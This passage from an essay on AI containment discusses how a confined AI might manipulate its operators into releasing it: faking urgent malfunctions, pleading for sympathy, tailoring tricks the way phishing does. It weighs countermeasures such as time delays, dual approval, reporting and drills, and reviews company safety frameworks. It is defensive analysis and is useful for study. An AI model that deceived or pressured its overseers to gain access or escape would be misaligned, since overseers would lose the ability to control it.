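A laboratory can also screen its few operators, but Babcock and colleagues warn that high stakes cause stress and mistakes, and that even carefully chosen staff could face "extremely clever trickery". Screening before hiring can't reveal how someone will feel about an AI after working with it for a year. Under its programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, the US military keeps assessing them on the job and expects them to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. An AI laboratory could ask staff to report growing attached to the AI, but few will if they expect to lose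 their jobs for it.

### Committing in advance to refuse

A promise not to release an AI is weak protection if the person who made it can break it alone. Several AI-box gatekeepers were certain they would never release the AI but let it out within hours.

Banks use time-delay locks, which keep a safe shut for a set period after someone enters the right code, so a frightened clerk can truthfully tell a robber that nobody can open it immediately. A laboratory could delay every increase in the AI's access by a day. The AI would then gain less from threatening or rushing an operator, and the operator could sleep on the decision and ask a colleague, which the AI-box rules forbid. The delay would do little against an AI that has spent months earning trust.

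Delays are a problem when a request really is urgent, and an AI that fakes a malfunction will try to make its request look urgent. The laboratory could let any one person reduce the AI's access immediately, but require a second approval and a delay before anyone increases it. Staff might then lose a day's work to a real malfunction, but faking one wouldn't get the AI online.

OpenAI adopted a similar default after the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its most serious monitoring alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the staff who let a test continue in June would have needed a reason to keep it running.

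### Does training help?

For years, companies have trained employees to recognise phishing, but recent trials have found that the training does little. In a 2025 study by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, received ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months. Some of those who clicked a link got a lesson on the spot, while a control group got none. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percent lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

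The content of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fall for a later message, but most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

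Two other large trials had similar results. Andrew Rozema and James Davis studied more than 12,000 employees of an American financial technology company and found that training didn't significantly change how many people clicked or how many reported the message. Messages that were harder to recognize raised the click rate from 7 to 15 percent. An earlier trial by Daniele Lain and colleagues, with more than 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that the usual lesson after a click could even make people more likely to fall for later messages, possibly because it made them feel protected.

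A laboratory can give five operators much more training and attention than a hospital can give its employees, who have other work to do and receive phishing messages among hundreds of legitimate ones. But the phishing messages came from strangers and weren't tailored to the recipient, whereas a confined AI would have a better chance to learn what its operators respond to. Instead of an email about vacation policy, it might send a believable fault report. The trials are therefore a reason not to count on an annual course, but they don't show that intensive training would fail.

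Lain and colleagues had better results with reporting. When employees could flag suspicious emails with a button, enough of them did so quickly enough for the company to detect new phishing campaigns, and they kept reporting throughout the trial. This way, one alert person can protect many others. If an operator's report is enough to pause the AI, training people to report anything odd may help more than training them to resist every trick.

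Babcock and colleagues recommend testing an AI's supervisors with "appropriately varied drills". One of the administrator's coworkers could pose as the AI in messages, reporting a false fault one month and pleading for sympathy another, and record how the administrator responds. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes a related exercise in which a security researcher takes the AI's place and tries to get out. Drills take staff time and can cause resentment, but they would begin to show how often trained staff give in, a figure missing from all the calculations about gatekeepers.

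### How companies and regulators treat manipulation

A laboratory's rules depend partly on what the company and the law count as a serious danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, originally included persuasion. In the 2023 version, the highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects of a superhuman AI.

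In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi called the argument for removing the category "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI.

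OpenAI's criteria make more sense for election propaganda than for a confined AI. Propaganda usually works gradually, and other people can answer it. A gatekeeper might release an AI in a moment, and nobody could reliably recall a copy that had left. None of OpenAI's three substitutes is aimed at a model that manipulates the company's own staff. The framework lists "undermining safeguards" and "autonomous replication" as research topics, which could partly cover this case, but OpenAI makes fewer firm commitments about them than about the tracked categories.

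The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation again, because OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. The framework sets risk levels for cyberattacks and weapons but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring a model after release may address the danger better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring after release can't protect the people who work with a model before then, when it is most likely to be confined.

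A gatekeeper's mistake fits better under the framework's "loss of control" category, which includes a model evading its developer's controls or committing what would be extortion if a human did it. The category's levels mention deception and evading monitoring, but not how easily a model could persuade an employee.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The new threshold is for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It doesn't address the risk that a model might manipulate people for its own ends.

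The EU's code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Its definition covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. A person who can release a dangerous AI is arguably such a decision-maker, though the phrase was probably written with politicians and officials in mind.

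These policies may soon change again. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December. A useful addition would be a test of whether a model can get trained staff to break an access rule.

### Will commercial pressure loosen the rules?

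The objection to all these measures is that a company in a race will drop them. Sotala expects competition to work against strict confinement, as do Babcock and colleagues, and OpenAI's policies offer some support. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but dropped that limit in its April 2025 update. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change publicly and to make sure that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

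OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It also accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and said that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays". Babcock and colleagues had predicted that responsible developers might accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude, and 20 percent is well within that.

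But OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company, and the changes it announced were mostly about software, monitoring and training. They don't show that a company would make similar sacrifices to prevent manipulation that hasn't yet caused a disaster.

Commercial pressure probably affects some measures much more than others. Restricting an AI to yes-or-no answers gives up most of what a company wants to sell, so the restriction is unlikely to last. Requiring a second signature on a firewall change takes only a few minutes. For rules this easy to follow, carelessness is a greater danger than commercial pressure. A company could watch for it by having outsiders run drills and publish how often staff fail.

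### Does confinement only buy time?

Babcock and colleagues think that even good containment is only a tool for testing AIs and making them trustworthy. Armstrong and O'Rourke go further and argue that their oracles could remain safe all the way up to superintelligence. Even if they are right, their design would protect people only from AIs that developers build and use that way, and it would rule out most of what people want AIs to do.

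Delaying an AI's escape can help a lot if developers use the time well. A laboratory that keeps an AI confined for a year can run more tests, fix faults, or decide not to continue. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. A developer that uses the year only to make its model more capable may have the same staff guarding a more persuasive AI.

Efforts to make an AI trustworthy can also make it harder to confine. In value learning, one proposed method, an AI learns what people care about so that it can help them. Babcock and colleagues note that the same information would help it manipulate them. They suggest looking for a subset of that information that is enough for developing value learning but not for social engineering. They also expect that hiding information will become less effective and that laboratories will need stronger protections. The enzyme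 laboratory could keep its AI from learning about the staff's hopes and worries, but a developer who wants an AI to care about people has to teach it about them.
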